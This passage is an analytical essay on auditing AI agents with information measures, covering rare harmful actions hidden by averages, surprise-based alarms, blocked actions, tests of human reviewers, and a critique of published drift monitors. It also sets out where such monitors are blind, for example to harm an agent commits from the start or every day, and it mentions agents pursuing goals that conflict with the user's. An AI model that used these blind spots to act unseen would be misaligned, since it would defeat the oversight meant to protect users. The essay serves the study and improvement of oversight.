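The deviation adds only that much to the entropy rate, whether it is a spelling mistake or the deletion of a customer's records. Mutual information is no more sensitive to such deviations. It is zero if they are independent, and it cannot exceed the entropy, so even deviations at exactly every 10,000th step give at most 0.0015 bits of mutual information between any two actions. In an earlier example, estimating mutual information from counts of 1,000 pairs of actions, with 20 types of action, produced about 0.26 bits of spurious information, roughly 180 times as much.

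The deviation is much easier to see in the loss for that one action than in an average. A forecaster who gave it a probability of one in 10,000 has a log loss of 13.3 bits when it happens, so the auditor can set an alarm for any single action with a high loss. The alarm detects surprise rather than harm, so most of the actions it flags may be harmless, and it won't flag a harmful act that the agent commits every day, because the forecaster will expect it.

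The auditor therefore needs rules about particular acts as well as averages. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score so that good results elsewhere cannot hide a rare catastrophe. But their safety score is also an average. It is one minus the product of the frequency of violations and their average severity, so an agent that does the worst possible thing in one task out of 10,000 scores 0.9999. To deal with this, they treat any deterioration in safety as a breach of a hard limit.

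Hsu and colleagues likewise require an agent to pass certain tests no matter how well it performs on average. They also want a list of prohibited actions, and software that blocks those actions where possible. If the software works, the auditor no longer needs to estimate how often the agent would choose the blocked actions.

Where software cannot block an act, a person may have to approve it, and that person's predictability can be a warning sign. A reviewer who approves everything is easy to predict, but the mutual information between the approvals and the soundness of the proposals is zero. Hsu and colleagues suggest measuring how long reviewers take and how often they reject or edit a proposal. They also suggest planting incorrect proposals, whose actions are blocked even if approved, to see how many the reviewers catch.

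### Information measures as live monitors

Some researchers have proposed using information measures as alarms for deployed agents. Reid, Hafez and Nazeri (2025), in *Mutual Information Tracks Policy Coherence in Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated robot arm to reach a target and tracked the mutual information between its state and its action, rather than between two actions. Over 200,000 training steps, this mutual information rose from 0.84 to 2.83 bits, while the entropy of the actions fell from 8.37 to 6.68 bits.

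Reid and colleagues call the trained policy nearly deterministic and claim that the state determines almost two thirds of the choice of action. However, they calculated that share by dividing the mutual information, 2.83 bits, by the entropy of the state rather than the entropy of the action. The state removes only 42% of the uncertainty about the action. The remaining 3.85 bits equal the uncertainty of a choice among about 14 equally likely actions. Some of that uncertainty may come from their coarse bins for the state, and some from pooling all the data since the start of training.

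They then froze the policy and added noise either to the arm's observations, to imitate a faulty sensor, or to its actions, to imitate a faulty motor. The table gives the changes they report, in bits, where S′ is the next state.

| Measure | Faulty motor | Faulty sensor |
|---|---|---|
| I(S;A) | +0.003 | −0.058 |
| I(A;S′) | −0.177 | −0.668 |
| I(S,A;S′) | −0.119 | −0.589 |
| I(S;S′) | −0.80 | −1.83 |

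The last three measures fell much further with the faulty sensor, and Reid and colleagues conclude that such patterns can identify the source of a fault. The evidence is thin. Their summary describes a pronounced loss of information between states and actions under sensor noise, but the reported loss is only 0.058 bits. They give detailed results for only one of four training runs, on one simulated arm, and did not test whether the pattern identifies faults in new runs.

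Counting errors could also explain part of the changes. Each value comes from counts over 2,000 steps, in which the arm visited about 27 binned states. The number of different actions fell from about 150 to 61 after the noise began. By the formula for spurious information, adapted to two variables with different numbers of values, that drop alone would reduce the spurious part of the measured I(S;A) from 1.4 bits to 0.6. The formula exaggerates when many combinations rarely occur, but an error of this size would be larger than most of the changes in the table. A shuffled baseline would help show how much of each change is spurious.

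Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026), in *The Informational Cost of Agency*, propose a single measure that they call bipredictability:

P = I(S,A;S′) / [H(S) + H(A) + H(S′)].

The test used 21 simulated half-cheetahs, with eight disturbances for each, such as noise, a push or stronger gravity. The monitor tracked P and three related measures, and raised an alarm if any of them moved more than three standard deviations from its normal value. It flagged 89.3% of the 168 disturbances, while the same rule applied to the reward flagged 44.0%. The median delay was 42 measurement windows, compared with 184 for reward.

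Four measures have more chances to raise an alarm than one, so it is fairer to compare reward's 44% detection rate with their individual rates, which were between 69% and 73%. A more serious problem is that Hafez and colleagues did not test separately for false alarms. After each disturbance, the monitor had about 36,000 steps in which a single threshold crossing counted as a detection. That is 120 windows of 300 steps, not counting overlapping ones. If the values were normally distributed and nothing had changed, one measure would still cross its threshold in about 28% of such periods, and at least one of four independent measures would do so in 73%. The actual measures are related, so the combined figure would be lower, but without tests on undisturbed agents we can't tell how many detections were due to chance.

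*A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues, 2026) sets out the theory behind the measure. It proves that P cannot exceed one half, because mutual information can never be more than half the sum of the entropies involved. The half-cheetahs had an average P of 0.33, compared with 0.48 for a double pendulum, which takes no actions. The paper attributes the gap to agency. But an agent that ignores what it sees can also score one third. For example, if the state is one bit, the agent's action is a coin toss, and the next state is the exclusive-or of the two, then P = 1/3.

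A fault can also leave P unchanged. For the slip-free signal follower, I(S,A;S′) is 0.531 bits and each entropy is one bit, so P is 0.177. P stays at 0.177 if the agent slips one time in ten, or even if it chooses at random, because its actions never affect the signal. The related measure H(S,A|S′) does change, rising from 0.469 to 0.938 bits when the agent slips one time in ten.

The same paper tested the monitor on conversations between language models. It detected every contradiction, change of topic and irrelevant remark that the experimenters inserted, but so did existing methods that compare the texts' meaning. The monitor's advantage is that it needs only word counts and little computation. *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops* (2026) examines ordinary work conversations, but all 58 involve the same person, and the paper calls its results descriptive.

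The evidence for the robot monitors comes from the company that proposed them, Semarx Research, and its collaborators. No outside group appears to have tested them. After measuring such a monitor's false alarms on the agent in question, an auditor could reasonably use it as a low-effort way to decide when to look more closely.

### Predictable and harmful

An agent can be perfectly predictable and still do only harm. Suppose a signal follower always takes the wrong action. Anyone who knows this can predict its action from the colour without error, and every replay will match. All its information measures equal those of an agent that is always right, because swapping the names of two actions does not change these measures. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and accurate about its own confidence while pursuing goals that conflict with the user's.

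Predictability makes an agent that is always wrong easier to correct. If an engineer swaps the wires so that each command triggers the other action, the agent will always be right. Rewiring can't fix an agent that is wrong at random half the time, because its actions have no mutual information with the colour and, by the data processing inequality, no rewiring can create any.

A repair is also quicker to check if the fault was predictable. If an agent always failed in a certain situation, and is deterministic both before and after the repair, one clean run shows that the repair worked in that situation. If the fault used to appear in one run out of five, an auditor needs 14 clean runs in a row to be 95% confident that it has become rarer.

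These advantages depend on whether someone recognises that the conduct is harmful and can stop it in time. A payment agent that sends money to the wrong account every night is easy to diagnose, but the money may already be gone. Until someone swaps the wires, the signal follower that is always wrong makes twice as many errors as one that acts at random. A monitor that looks only for changes will never raise an alarm if the follower has been wrong from the start.
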